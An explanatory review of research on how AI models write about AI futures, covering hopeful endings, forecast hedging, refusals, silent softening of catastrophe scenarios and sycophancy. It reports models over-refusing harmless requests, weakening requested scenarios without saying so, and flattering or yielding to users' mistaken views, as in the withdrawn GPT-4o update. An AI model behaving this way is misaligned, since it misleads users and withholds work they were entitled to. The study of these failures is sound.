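A fair test would give every version of a model the same document opening, collect many continuations and have people classify the endings without knowing which version wrote them. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) shows that giving every version the same opening is practical. Seven base and tuned versions of two model families wrote stories under the same plain heading, with no chat formatting and the same sampling settings, and only 11 of the 1,400 stories were empty. However, the researchers did not classify the endings, and the prompts covered subjects such as the last phone call ever made.

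A test on AI futures should give the base model, and the version saved after each stage of post-training, the openings of a short story, a government memo and a forecast, all about the same system and all stopping before the outcome is clear. It could then repeat the openings in chat format to separate the effects of training and format. The test should also set the temperature carefully. Karouzos and colleagues used 0.6 for every version, although the base model's developers recommend 1.0, and this probably made the base model's output less varied.

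The margin of error depends heavily on the number of stories sampled. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* collected 20 stories for each prompt from each version. If half of 20 stories end in catastrophe, the margin of error is about 22 percentage points either way, nearly as large as the fall from 50% to 27% in the invented example. With 400 stories, it is about five points.

The people classifying the endings should receive the texts in random order and use categories fixed in advance, such as catastrophe, serious but limited harm, mixed outcome and good outcome. Stories that break down or never reach an ending need their own category. Thennal D K and Hatzel left the base model out of their study because its stories were incoherent and often missed the word limit. Discarding only the failed stories could skew the results, because an elaborate disaster may be harder to finish than a simple success.

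A chat model's prose is often easy to recognise, so readers might guess whether a base model or a chat model wrote a text. Hamilton and Mimno found that Claude titled 56% of its stories "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret". Readers could instead be given plain plot summaries. Thennal D K and Hatzel used GPT-5 to reduce stories to their themes, actions and outcomes, though people would need to check a sample of such summaries for endings that had been made milder.

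The results would also test the formula. If each kind of ending gets a fixed reward, preference tuning should change the log odds of catastrophe by the same amount for every opening. The shift that lowers the chance of catastrophe from 50% to 27% for a story opening would lower it from 10% to about 4% for a memo opening. If the shifts differed, either the reward for a hopeful ending would depend on the kind of document, or training would have departed from the formula. Outside researchers could run all of this on OLMo, because its developers release a version from each stage. Only the companies that make ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini could do the same for those models, because they do not release the base models.

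## Hedged forecasts and hopeful endings

A chat model asked what AI will do to the world by 2040 may answer that AI brings both great promise and serious risk. This answer is hedging, because it commits to so little that nothing could prove it wrong. If asked for a story set in the same year, the model may commit to an outcome, but a reassuring one, such as a crisis that ends with people coming together.

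Hedged forecasts and hopeful endings can distort a portrayal of AI's future in opposite directions, although both look cautious. Suppose the evidence supports a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2040. A model that moves every estimate towards 50% might report 10%, which makes the catastrophe seem likelier than it is, while a model that ends every story well would leave the catastrophe out.

### Tidy endings and happy endings

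*StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) compared how people and models tell the same story. A language model turned each of 10,272 published short stories into a writing prompt. Five models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5) then each wrote a story for every prompt. Including the human originals, there were 61,608 stories, averaging about 4,750 words.

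The researchers looked for differences in storytelling, not just style, by having GPT-5.1 compare human and model versions of 100 stories and propose questions with a fixed set of answers, such as whether the protagonist's choices or outside events resolve the plot. Merging duplicates left 304 questions, or features, which Gemini 3 Flash answered for each story. Two people who checked 240 of these answers agreed with Gemini 86% of the time on average and with each other 77% of the time.

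| Feature | Human stories | Model stories |
|---|---|---|
| The narrator comments on the theme | 52% | 77% |
| There are no subplots | 57% | 79% |
| The story treats the protagonist's choices as morally mixed | 59% | 38% |
| The protagonist's choice resolves the plot | 46% | 69% |
| Inner understanding or acceptance resolves the main events | 27% | 47% |

Only the last two rows concern endings, and neither measures whether things turn out well. A story in which an engineer calmly accepts the end of the world would count as resolved through acceptance. *StoryScope* is therefore good evidence that models write tidy endings, but not that they write happy ones. Gemini's stories, for example, had the tidiest endings of the five models but also the bleakest settings.

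Some of the tidiness may come from the prompts. A model wrote them, and the researchers told it to convey each story's theme. One prompt, about a bone specialist who joins a police investigation, asks the writer to show the case "forever altering her perspective on the living and the dead". A model that ends this story with a change of heart and a stated lesson is partly following instructions that the original author didn't have.

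Light editing doesn't remove these habits. When the researchers had Gemini rewrite the clichés and overwrought passages in 278 of its own stories, a classifier using only narrative features could still recognise the stories almost as well as before. Polishing the prose of a model's AI scenario will probably leave its plot intact too.

Tian, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?*, measured happy endings more directly. They gave GPT-4 the reworded titles, genres and opening situations of recent films and had it write the plots. Trained readers then sorted the human and GPT-4 plots by how the main character's fortunes rise and fall. Plots that decline steadily made up 14.6% of the human set and 1.3% of GPT-4's. Plots that fall, recover and fall again made up 9.3% and 1.7%. GPT-4 also placed the major setback and the climax earlier,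 which left less room for things to go wrong. The model is old, but this is the clearest count available of how rarely a chat model wrote stories that end badly.

The endings of model-written stories are often predictable. *Spoiler Alert* (Sui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) had a model read stories one sentence at a time and guess the ending 100 times at each point. Over the last fifth of the text, about 79% of its guesses were right for stories by leading models, compared with 39% for stories from *The New Yorker*. The figures for two collections of amateur stories were 69% and 63%, so the gap between professionals and amateurs was larger than the gap between amateurs and models. The guesser was also a language model, so it may have found other models' stories easier to predict.

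### Stability over change

Rettberg and Wigers (2025), in *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, studied what a model writes when given almost no direction. They gave gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, the prompt "Write a 1500 word potential American story", and varied the nationality to generate 50 stories for each of 236 countries, or 11,800 in all. They counted words in all the stories and closely read those for four countries, along with samples from many others.

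Most of the stories had the same plot. The protagonist lives in a small town or village, or returns to one from the city, and finds that people have lost touch with their traditions. She organises a festival or another community event, the town revives, and she stays. In the Norwegian version, a forest spirit warns her that the village has fallen out of balance with nature. By the end, little has changed except that people again value what they already had.

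The stories mostly simplify real conflicts to fit this plot. In one Palestinian story, soldiers force villagers into a refugee camp, and the villagers respond with murals, vigils and poetry until the two sides negotiate a peace agreement. But another ends with soldiers returning and the struggle unresolved. Rettberg and Wigers suggest that the stories may be bland because the model averages its training text, or because OpenAI filtered and tuned it away from violence, but their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

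They also ask whether their own prompt caused the similarity. They added the odd word "potential" because, without it, the model often summarised existing novels. Asking for a national story may also invite heritage and folklore. The same plot is common in human entertainment. They cite a *New York Times* analysis which found that in 40% of 424 Hallmark television films, the heroine returns to the small town where she grew up.

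### What carries over to stories about AI

Neither collection is about the future of AI, so any conclusion about stories on that subject is an inference. That inference is fairly well supported for tidiness and stated morals. Russell and colleagues found these habits in all five models, and their classifier's accuracy did not differ significantly across the six genres they compared, which included science fiction. A model's story about AI will probably have one plot, a protagonist whose decision settles it, and a narrator who explains what it meant.

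A story about AI is unlikely to end with a festival, but a summit, a treaty or a new oversight board could similarly bring everyone together and restore the balance. A preference for stability would also matter more in such a story than in one about a Norwegian village, because people usually imagine AI futures to think about what might change permanently.

Science fiction by older models was warmer than human science fiction. *Evaluating LLM Story Generation through Large-scale Network Analysis of Social Structures* (Nonaka and Perry, 2025) used a program to score relationships between characters from −1 (hostile) to 1 (friendly), based on the mood of the passages in which they appear together. About 1,000 science-fiction stories by GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and their smaller versions averaged between 0.24 and 0.66, depending on the model, while 168 human stories averaged −0.06. However, the human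 stories came from Project Gutenberg, where most books are out of copyright, so changes in taste since the pulp era may explain part of the difference.

A request that resembles AI-risk writing could produce a pessimistic ending instead of a hopeful one, because a model continuing a date-by-date timeline like the one in *AI 2027* can draw on that scenario's well-known bad ending.

### How models place their probabilities

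The strongest claim that models hedge their forecasts comes from *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025), a report on a forecasting system built at the investment firm Bridgewater. According to the report, models often give a probability of around 60% for an event whose true probability is about 85%, and preference tuning is the likely cause.

In one example, OpenAI's o3 model calculated a better than 99% chance that a swimming record set 14 years earlier would survive another week. It then listed a few unlikely ways the forecast could fail, including a mistaken update to Wikipedia, and lowered its estimate to 97%.

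Hedging of this kind has a measurable cost. Forecasters often use the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the result (1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. If an event's true probability is q and the forecast is p, the expected score is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The first term is unavoidable, and the second is the penalty for stating the wrong probability. When the true probability is 85%, a forecast of 85% scores 0.1275 on average and a forecast of 60% scores 0.19. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

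Alur and colleagues correct for hedging by pushing each forecast away from 50%:

p′ = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ), with a greater than 1.

With a = √3, for example, 60% becomes 67% and 85% becomes 95%. They report that such corrections greatly improved accuracy and that changing the prompt did little.

Other researchers have found no such gain. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) applied the formula with a = √3 to models' averaged forecasts, and the Brier score got slightly worse, from 0.1517 to 0.1542. If those forecasts had been much too close to 50%, the score should have improved. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) cites a test on 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi in which leading models were systematically overconfident, the opposite of hedging. *TimeSeek* (2026) found that models performed best relative to market prices when those prices were near 50%, and worst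 when they were near 0% or 100%. Hedging would produce this pattern, but so would traders knowing more than the models about nearly settled questions.

Hedging towards 50% is therefore a fault of some forecasting systems, but not all. These tests used different models, questions and averaging methods, and any of these differences could explain the disagreement.

The evidence on wording also counts against the idea that chat models give overly cautious answers. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews research in which models tended to give decisive answers and seldom used words such as "possibly". It also cites a finding that models were less likely to explain a probability when the situation was more severe or the user sounded anxious. If the same is true of questions about AI catastrophe, a worried user might get less help understanding the probabilities than a calm one.

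*Wrong with Confidence* (2026) tested models on factual questions and found that 75.3% of their wrong answers carried no hedge. Models hedged more often when they were wrong (24.7% of answers) than when they were right (11.1%), but hedging was only a weak sign of error. It scored 0.56 at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

For AI futures, the best evidence on probabilities is Kauk's survey, in which the estimates of 241 models clustered around a 10% chance of catastrophe. Hedging could produce that figure, since running the correction formula backwards with a = √3 turns a 2% estimate into about 10%. Nobody has shown that this happened, and the simpler explanation is that models repeat published estimates. But because hedging could have this effect, a 10% estimate is not necessarily a sign of optimism or alarm.

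### Whether forecasts lean optimistic

In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) set out to measure optimism in 16 models. They described 60 everyday situations, such as a student preparing for an exam, and asked separately for the probability that things would go well and the probability that they would not. The two answers should add up to 100%. The researchers called a model optimistic if the total was higher, as it was for 14 of the 16.

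This score measures something other than optimism, as the two averages behind it show. Cho and Koshiyama published them for six models.

| Model | Average chance of success | Average chance of failure | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3% | 55.8% | Optimistic |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2% | 55.5% | Optimistic |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8% | 56.4% | Optimistic |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8% | 51.2% | Optimistic |
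| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1% | 55.6% | Optimistic |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4% | 48.9% | Pessimistic |

Claude Haiku 4.5 is labelled "optimistic" although it considered failure more likely than success, as did three of the other models. A high total shows that a model tends to say yes to whatever outcome the question names. Cho and Koshiyama recognise this in GPT-5.4-mini, describing it as overclaiming in both directions, but they still call 14 models optimistic in their headline. The situations have no correct answers, so the table doesn't show that the models were too gloomy either.

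The study is more useful as evidence about hedging. The instructions discouraged it, but depending on the model, 2% to 30% of answers were still exactly 50%. In a small side test, seven models rated how strongly they would recommend an action and, separately, its alternative. For six of them, the two ratings added up to between 13 and 69 points less than 100. Cho and Koshiyama call this caution about acting, but the low totals also mean that the models withheld support from both options.

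None of this involved AI futures, and no one has published a count of how often models' AI scenarios give both sides or end well. The closest substitute is still the set of happy, vague love stories that Beguš collected in 2023.

### Both habits in one paragraph

The following invented paragraph answers a request for a scenario about AI in hospitals in 2040.

"By 2040, AI could reshape hospital care in ways both promising and troubling. Some experts expect faster diagnosis, while others warn of dependence on a few suppliers. In 2036, a faulty update to a popular triage system caused delays in several countries. It was a wake-up call. Governments, companies and patients came together to agree on shared standards, and trust gradually returned. Challenges remain, but the lesson was clear: technology works best when people stay at its heart."

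| Words | What they do |
|---|---|
| "could reshape hospital care in ways both promising and troubling" | Hedging. This would be true of almost any 2040. |
| "Some experts expect … while others warn" | Hedging. The two views have no weights, and a narrator in 2040 would know who was right. |
| "caused delays in several countries" | A setback small enough to undo. Nobody in particular suffers. |
| "came together to agree on shared standards" | The hopeful ending. It does the work of the village festival, and no one has to give anything up. |
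| "Challenges remain" | Hedging again. It takes back a little of the happy ending without naming a challenge. |
| "the lesson was clear" | The stated moral that Russell and colleagues found so often. |

A version that commits to an outcome might read:

"In March 2036, an update to Corvane, the triage software in most European hospitals, began ranking heart patients over 80 as low priority. Nine weeks passed before a doctor in Ghent noticed, and by then about 4,100 people had died who would otherwise have lived. The lawsuits bankrupted Corvane's maker. Hospitals kept the software anyway, because they had laid off the nurses who used to do triage. In 2040 it still sorts patients in 19 countries, and ministers have twice postponed a law that would require a human check."

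A planner can use this version because it commits to details that could easily be wrong. A health ministry could ask how many nurses still know how to do triage, or how long a fault would take to be noticed. A hopeful version can also commit to who acts and what it costs. For example, one region's nurses refuse the update, their patients survive, and the other regions rehire staff at a cost of €9 billion a year.

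### When balance is the right answer

The first paragraph is defensible because nobody knows what hospitals will be like in 2040, and experts disagree widely about AI. A model that wrote only the second might lead readers to mistake one possibility for a prediction, as some investors seem to have done with the Citrini memo.

But a scenario should follow one path. Planners write several scenarios so that they can compare them, and a single scenario that mentions every possibility leaves them nothing to compare. The writer can state the uncertainty outside the story, in a separate sentence such as "We put the chance of a software fault killing more than 1,000 hospital patients in Europe by 2040 at about 5%." The reader then has a detailed case to plan for and an estimate of how likely it is.

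Hedging is easier to defend in forecasts, which should express uncertainty. But a balanced forecast still has to give the right probability, and listing considerations on each side doesn't do that. A forecast of 50% is a definite claim that the event is as likely as not, and it is a bad one if the evidence points to 5%.

### Does the hedging vary with the evidence?

Honest uncertainty should shrink as the evidence improves, whereas a habit will stay much the same. One way to test this is to collect questions for which the evidence supports a known probability q, compare it with the probability p that the model states, and fit the line

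log(p / (1 − p)) = α + β × log(q / (1 − q)).

The slope β measures hedging. If it is 1, the model's answers move in step with the evidence. If it is below 1, they vary too little, and at 0 they don't change with the evidence at all. The constant α measures bias in one direction. If it is positive for good outcomes and negative for bad ones, the model is optimistic. If it is positive for both, the model is only agreeing with the question, which *OptimismBench* did not distinguish from optimism.

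Cho and Koshiyama's other results give a rough idea of what such a test might find. When a situation included an explicit rate, such as a 25% acceptance rate, the models repeated it exactly. Replacing one encouraging sentence with a discouraging one also moved GPT-5.4's estimates by about 20 percentage points and Claude Sonnet's by about 26. But when five models received evidence that grew steadily stronger, their estimates moved the wrong way in 27% to 47% of the checks. So models respond to evidence, but unreliably when they have to judge its strength themselves.

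To test forecasts about AI, a researcher could write briefings about a fictional laboratory whose new model passes one, three or all of its ten safety audits, and ask a language model after each one for the chance of a serious accident within a year. The briefings don't give enough evidence for an exact probability, but the estimates should at least fall as the number of passes rises, and the prose should change too. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) converts phrases such as "probably" into numbers, using published averages of how people understand them. The same conversion would show whether a model writes "challenges remain" after every briefing.

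Stories need a different version of the test, because a story's ending doesn't have to be likely. The researcher could write two openings for the hospital story. In one, doctors review the software's decisions every day and can switch it off. In the other, nobody reviews them, the nurses have gone and the maker has stopped answering calls. If several hundred continuations of each opening end in recovery equally often, the events of the story do not affect how often the model writes a hopeful ending. A model might also avoid the disaster because of its safety training, so the researcher should repeat the test with a failure that harms nobody, such as a hospital chain going out of business.

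## Refusing or softening depictions of AI catastrophe

A user can rule out a hopeful ending by asking for a disaster, for example, "Write a scenario in which an AI kills four billion people by 2040 with an engineered virus." Whether the model writes it depends partly on its safety training and on any filters its developer runs. The table shows six possible responses, with invented examples.

| Response | What the user might receive |
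|---|---|
| Full compliance | The attack, the four billion deaths and the aftermath, with laboratory steps if the user asked for them |
| Compliance without technical detail | The same plot and death toll, but nothing about how to make the virus |
| Softening | An outbreak that kills 40,000 people before a vaccine arrives and engineers shut the AI down |
| Changing the subject | An essay on how governments prepare for pandemics |
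| Refusal | "I can't help with that", perhaps with a reason |
| Transfer to a weaker model | A scenario by an older model, which may be less well thought out |

Softening means writing the dark scenario a user asked for but making it smaller in scale, less detailed or less final. It is the hardest of these responses to notice, because the user receives a finished scenario and may have nothing to compare it with.

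Researchers who count refusals must decide how to classify these responses. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, counts an offer to do a different task as a refusal, and a watered-down answer that withholds the core of the request as partial compliance. Under these rules, an essay on pandemic planning is a refusal. The outbreak with 40,000 deaths is harder to classify, and a judge might call it full compliance because it depicts a disaster, as the user asked.

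### Refusals by the model and by filters

Some refusals come from the model itself. During post-training, the developer rewards it for declining harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The model learns which features usually distinguish the two, but it can wrongly refuse a harmless request that contains words common in harmful ones. A catastrophe scenario may contain many such words.

Other refusals come from a separate safety filter, usually a smaller model called a classifier. It estimates how likely the request, the answer or both are to belong to a prohibited category such as weapons or hacking. If this estimate passes a threshold, the system blocks the answer or sends the request to another model. Such a filter can easily flag harmless AI scenarios, because the machines in them often hack computers or release pathogens.

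Even when a filter is accurate, most of the requests it blocks can be harmless. As an invented example, suppose 100 requests in a million are dangerous, and a filter blocks 95% of those and 1% of the rest. It then blocks 95 dangerous requests and about 10,000 harmless ones. A developer might still accept this if one missed request could help someone build a weapon.

*GlobeBench* (2026) tests how well models can simulate an environment in text. Four Claude models refused between 41% and 80% of its items, and 99.4% of those refusals cited restrictions on cyber content. The filters leave a safety margin, so they can also block benign work such as general IT administration. Newer models refused less often, with Claude Opus 5.5 refusing 41% of items compared with 64% for Opus 5. The items were not about AI futures, but a scenario writer also has to work out how a system would respond to an action,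 so the same filters could block a scenario about a cyberattack.

Filters can also react to small differences in wording. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) asked models to choose between a sure option and a gamble. Opus 5.5 refused every time the decision concerned the model itself, and least often when the decision was for another AI agent. On one task, it refused 89% of calls when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure option did. The refusals came without reasons, so the researchers could not find the cause. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 refused none of the calls. If stories trigger the filter in the same way, a request for a story about the model's own takeover might fail more often than one about an invented machine, but this has not been tested.

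According to *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026), Anthropic's release documentation says that requests that trigger Fable 5's filters go to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. This apparently didn't happen in the study's tests, since all 1,945 refused items listed Fable 5 as the responding model. The system blocked 1,115 of 1,122 items on RareBench, a test of diagnosing rare diseases. On another medical test, 39 of 305 blocked responses already contained substantial clinical reasoning, so the block must sometimes have come after the model had started to answer.

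When a transfer works, the user gets an answer, but possibly from a less capable model. Anyone comparing AI scenarios from different models should therefore record which model wrote each one.

### From refusals to partial answers

Early chat models often refused harmless requests, a fault known as over-refusal. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) recount in *RefusalBench* that the first test for it was XSTest, a set of 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones. One is a question about how to "kill" a computer process. OR-Bench later expanded the approach to 80,000 prompts and found that, across 32 models, those with stronger safety training also tended to refuse harmless requests more often.

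Many early refusals were abrupt. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) collected 144 refusals in which GPT-4o gave no explanation, and 72% of them had identical wording. Newer models vary their wording more and give reasons.

Developers have since moved towards training that judges how safe the answer is, not just how dangerous the request sounds. OpenAI introduced such a method, called safe completions, with GPT-5 in August 2025. The aim is to give the most useful answer that is still safe. A simple version of the reward would be

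reward = helpfulness × safety,

with both scores between 0 and 1. Suppose a user asks for a pandemic story with working laboratory steps. A refusal might score 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, and a story with the steps 1 × 0 = 0. The same story without them might score 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so training would favour it.

A reward like this could also encourage softening. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a grader gave a story with four billion deaths only 0.8 for safety because it was so grim. Its total would be at most 0.8. A version with 40,000 deaths that scored 0.9 for helpfulness and 1 for safety would win, although neither version contained anything dangerous. There is no published evidence that graders mark down grim stories. If they do, models could soften more stories while refusing fewer requests, and refusal rates alone would not show the softening.

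Current models have nearly stopped refusing the prompts in XSTest but still refuse many harder ones. In August 2026, Jordan found refusal rates of 0.4% to 2.8% on XSTest and 15.2% to 45.2% on FalseReject, a more recent set of prompts that look harmful but are not. On the hard part of OR-Bench, a separate filter blocked 17.4% of the prompts sent to Claude Opus 5, and the model itself refused another 6.2%. Retraining the model alone would not fix the filter's refusals, which made up about three-quarters of the total.

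Weidener and colleagues gave 19 models the same 141 requests for help with protein design, with targets ranging from ordinary human proteins to toxins and proteins from dangerous pathogens. Refusal rates varied from 0.1% to 94.6%. Nine of 18 leading models also gave hedged, partial help with the riskiest targets, which a count of refusals does not capture.

Models almost never refuse to write ordinary fiction. In the *StoryScope* experiment by Russell and colleagues, models refused only 24 of about 51,000 stories. The stories covered all kinds of subjects, so the rate for AI catastrophes could be higher. The count also doesn't show how many of the other stories were milder than their prompts required.

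### What specifications allow in fiction

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec permits models to depict a terrible event in a story but prohibits instructions for causing it (OpenAI, 2025). Models should not normally produce extreme gore, but they may in artistic, historical and similar contexts where it is appropriate. The spec makes no such exception for detailed, actionable steps for causing serious harm, and its ban explicitly covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

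The rules on disallowed content don't list AI takeover or human extinction as forbidden subjects. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) said earlier that year that "no idea is inherently off limits for discussion" as long as the model isn't causing significant harm. Together, these statements should allow a story in which an AI kills everyone. It is less clear whether the AI could give a persuasive speech in favour of doing so, because models must not praise extremist agendas that promote violence, though the examples for that rule concern real movements such as ISIS, not fictional machines.

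The Model Spec also says that a model should not refuse a request just because it mentions a weapon. The model should give the volume of a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre if the user shows no intention of building it, but should decline if the user wants to know how much explosive to buy. Keyword matching could not distinguish these requests, since both are about the same bomb.

Several of the approved answers are partial. A user who asks for an explicit love scene gets a love scene without explicit detail, and a user who asks how to build a remotely detonated bomb gets a general explanation of how remote activation is engineered, with nothing about explosives. Both answers open with a statement of what the model won't provide. A model that softened an AI catastrophe could include a similar statement, so the user would at least know that the scenario was milder than requested.

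OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version in October 2026, organised around five values, including harm minimisation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the two versions similar in philosophy and practice, with the company's "red line" principles unchanged, so the 2025 rules on fiction are probably still a fair guide to OpenAI's policy.

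*SpecEval* (2025), which tests whether models follow behaviour specifications, includes sample good and bad answers to a direct question about how advanced AI will become. The bad answer says that AI will inevitably surpass humans in everything and that the result will be extinction or permanent subjugation. The good one says that AI will probably remain a set of "sophisticated tools designed to augment human capabilities".

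The bad answer is rightly labeled bad, because nobody can know that extinction is inevitable. But the good answer also makes a doubtful prediction, partly on the grounds that current systems cannot improve themselves beyond their design. That is weaker evidence now that AI does a growing share of AI research. A model trained on such pairs might learn to be reassuring when it should be uncertain. These are test examples, though, and they don't show what any company trained on or how a model would respond to a request for fiction.

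### How to measure softening

No published study appears to have tested what models leave out when asked to depict an AI takeover or human extinction. Kauk's survey of models' extinction estimates comes closest. Of 3,330 calls, 96.7% produced a valid answer, 70 failed for technical reasons, and only 40 produced replies that were unusable for other reasons, so models seldom refused to discuss the subject. But giving a probability with a short explanation is much less demanding than writing a scene in which people die.

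A direct test could ask many models to depict the same AI catastrophe as a story and as a planning scenario, without asking how to cause it. The test should include matched requests in which an asteroid kills the same number of people. If a model softened only the AI version, the softening would be due to the subject of AI rather than a general reluctance to write about mass death.

When measuring the refusal rate, researchers should count refusals by the model, blocks by a filter and transfers separately. Leaving out blocked answers would skew the results. For example, if half of a model's scenarios ended in catastrophe and a filter blocked 40% of those but none of the others, catastrophes would make up only 37.5% of the scenarios that reach the user.

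Death tolls are easiest to compare on a logarithmic scale. If the user asks for D deaths and the scenario contains d, the reduction is

s = log₁₀(D / d).

If a prompt asks for four billion deaths and the model writes a scenario with 40,000, s = 5, a reduction of five orders of magnitude. Scenarios with no deaths need a separate category because the formula is undefined when d is zero. Scenarios that don't state a number also need a separate category, since being vague about the toll is another way to soften it.

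Whether a catastrophe is reversed matters as much as its death toll. Readers could record whether society recovers fully, partly or not at all, and whether people regain control of the AI. If a user asks for a permanent takeover and humans undo it in the last paragraph, the story does not fulfill the request, even if millions die first.

The test should also record whether a story shows the harm directly, as in "Ngozi held her brother's hand until the ventilator stopped", or reports it from a distance, as in "By Tuesday nobody in Lagos was answering". Good writers often keep violence off the page, so a distant account is not necessarily softened. To see whether models keep harm at a distance more often than people do, researchers would need stories that people wrote in response to the same request.

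Automated judges could do much of the scoring, but people should check a sample. When Jordan's judges and a human reader disagreed about whether a model had complied, the judges had usually marked a compliant answer as a refusal or as partial compliance.

A model that never refuses anything would do well on all these measures, so the test also needs some requests that a model ought to decline. Youden's J combines the two kinds of request:

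J = share of dangerous requests refused − share of harmless requests refused.

A score of 1 means a model refuses every dangerous request and no harmless ones, and a score of 0 means it refuses both equally often. In the protein-design test by Weidener and colleagues, Grok 4.20 had the highest score, 0.787, but only the seventh-highest overall refusal rate. A high refusal rate is therefore poor evidence that a model distinguishes dangerous requests from harmless ones.

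### Plausible disasters and dangerous details

Emergency planners have good reason to want disaster scenarios that are both plausible and severe. A hospital group, for example, might ask for one in which a faulty AI shuts down the electricity grid for three weeks. The group needs to know when the generators run out of fuel, which patients to move first and what happens if the telephones fail too. It doesn't need working code for attacking a grid, so leaving that out barely affects the scenario's usefulness.

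A softened scenario could harm a group preparing for a blackout far more than a refusal would. If the model shortens the blackout to two days, the group may store too little fuel and believe it has prepared for the worst. After a refusal, the group knows it has no scenario and can ask someone else.

The case for limits is strongest when the text would help someone cause harm. A working recipe for a pathogen is just as dangerous in a novel as in a manual, since a reader can copy it out. A novelist loses little by leaving the recipe out, because few readers could tell whether it was right.

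Some requests fall between these cases. An electricity company might need to know how an attacker could disable its backup controls, but the same explanation would help an attacker. Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, when information has both harmful and legitimate uses, models should leave out "strategic insights that could amplify the risk of harm" as well as instructions. Read broadly, that could exclude a convincing account of why a defence failed, which may be the part the company most needs. A model usually can't tell from a chat who is asking, so developers could handle these requests better by verifying users and giving approved organisations more access, instead of making every scenario vaguer.

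## Matching the user's own view of AI risk

A request to a chat model often reveals what the user thinks about AI. Suppose one user writes that AI terrifies them and asks for a scenario for 2040, and another writes that they can't wait for the abundance AI will bring and asks for the same thing. If the first gets a catastrophe and the second a golden age, the cause may be sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the view its user appears to hold. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) points out that this agreement often makes responses less truthful.

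Sycophancy can make a model's answers more pessimistic or more optimistic, depending on the user's own view, whereas a habit of writing happy endings only makes them more optimistic. The same model can seem gloomy to some people and cheerful to others, and neither group has much reason to suspect a bias, because the answers sound right to them.

### Why tuning rewards agreement

Raters tend to like answers that agree with them, so preference tuning rewards agreement. In 2022, Perez and colleagues used test questions written by language models and found that larger models, and models with more preference tuning, could be more sycophantic. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in several assistants across several kinds of task. They also found that both people and reward models sometimes preferred a polished, agreeable answer to a correct one. *Institutional AI* (2026), which summarises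 this research, adds that sycophancy is hard to catch because an agreeable answer looks cooperative and passes the usual tests of helpfulness.

Prompts often contain clues to the rater's opinion, and a model that uses them can please raters who disagree with each other. If half of the raters think AI will probably destroy humanity and half think the idea is silly, a model that gives everyone the same answer gains nothing by taking a side. *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* reports that OpenAI has acknowledged that raters tend to prefer answers that match their own politics.

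Users can strengthen the effect after a model's release. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that people trusted sycophantic models more. If users also rate those models higher and the developer trains on the ratings, the next model will be even more sycophantic.

Something like this happened in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users and endorse their bad ideas. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and later explained that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

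### How a user's view reaches the answer

A user doesn't have to state an opinion for the model to respond to it. The examples below are invented.

| Route | Example |
|---|---|
| Stated opinion | "I think AI will probably kill us all. Write a scenario for 2040." |
| Loaded word | "Write me one of those doomer scenarios for 2040." |
| Stated profession | "I do safety research at an AI company. Write a scenario for 2040." |
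| Earlier turns | The user has spent half an hour arguing that people exaggerate the risk, then asks for a scenario. |
| Stored memory | In March the user mentioned stopping pension payments because of AI. In June the same user asks for a scenario and gives no opinion. |

No published experiment seems to vary a user's attitude to AI and measure the resulting forecast or story. The closest experiments use factual questions.

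The clearest result comes from *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), which added a user's mistaken opinion to each question, in words such as "I believe the answer is X". The models agreed with the mistake 63.7% of the time on average, ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%. They would have made some of these mistakes anyway, but adding the opinion raised the rate sharply.

In the same experiment, users were described as beginner, intermediate or advanced, which changed the rate by no more than 4.4% for any model. An advanced user's opinion is normally better evidence than a beginner's, so a model that treated opinions as evidence should have agreed with advanced users more often. The models seem to have followed the user's opinion regardless of the user's expertise.

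*I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a November 2026 test of 15 models in conversations of several turns. Researchers at UNESCO and University College London asked the models climate questions, then objected to answers that were correct. All 15 models gave up a significant share of those answers, mostly at the first objection. The researchers didn't publish results by model, so users can't look up how a particular chatbot did. BusinessGreen's headline, *'Sycophantic by design'* (2026), is a little unfair to developers. They chose to reward approval, but OpenAI probably wouldn't have withdrawn its GPT-4o update if flattery had been the aim.

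Illingworth then tried similar pressure on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in 27 conversations about false climate claims. Only ChatGPT gave way, after Illingworth claimed to be a scientist. The test is too small to show how often this happens, but a claimed profession may matter more in an argument than in a single question.

There is less evidence about the effect of memory. *Interaction context often increases sycophancy in LLMs*, a study cited in *SWAY* (2026), found what its title says, and stored memories are a form of context. It is reasonable to expect a remark the user made in March to influence a scenario they request in June, though probably less than the same remark in the request itself.

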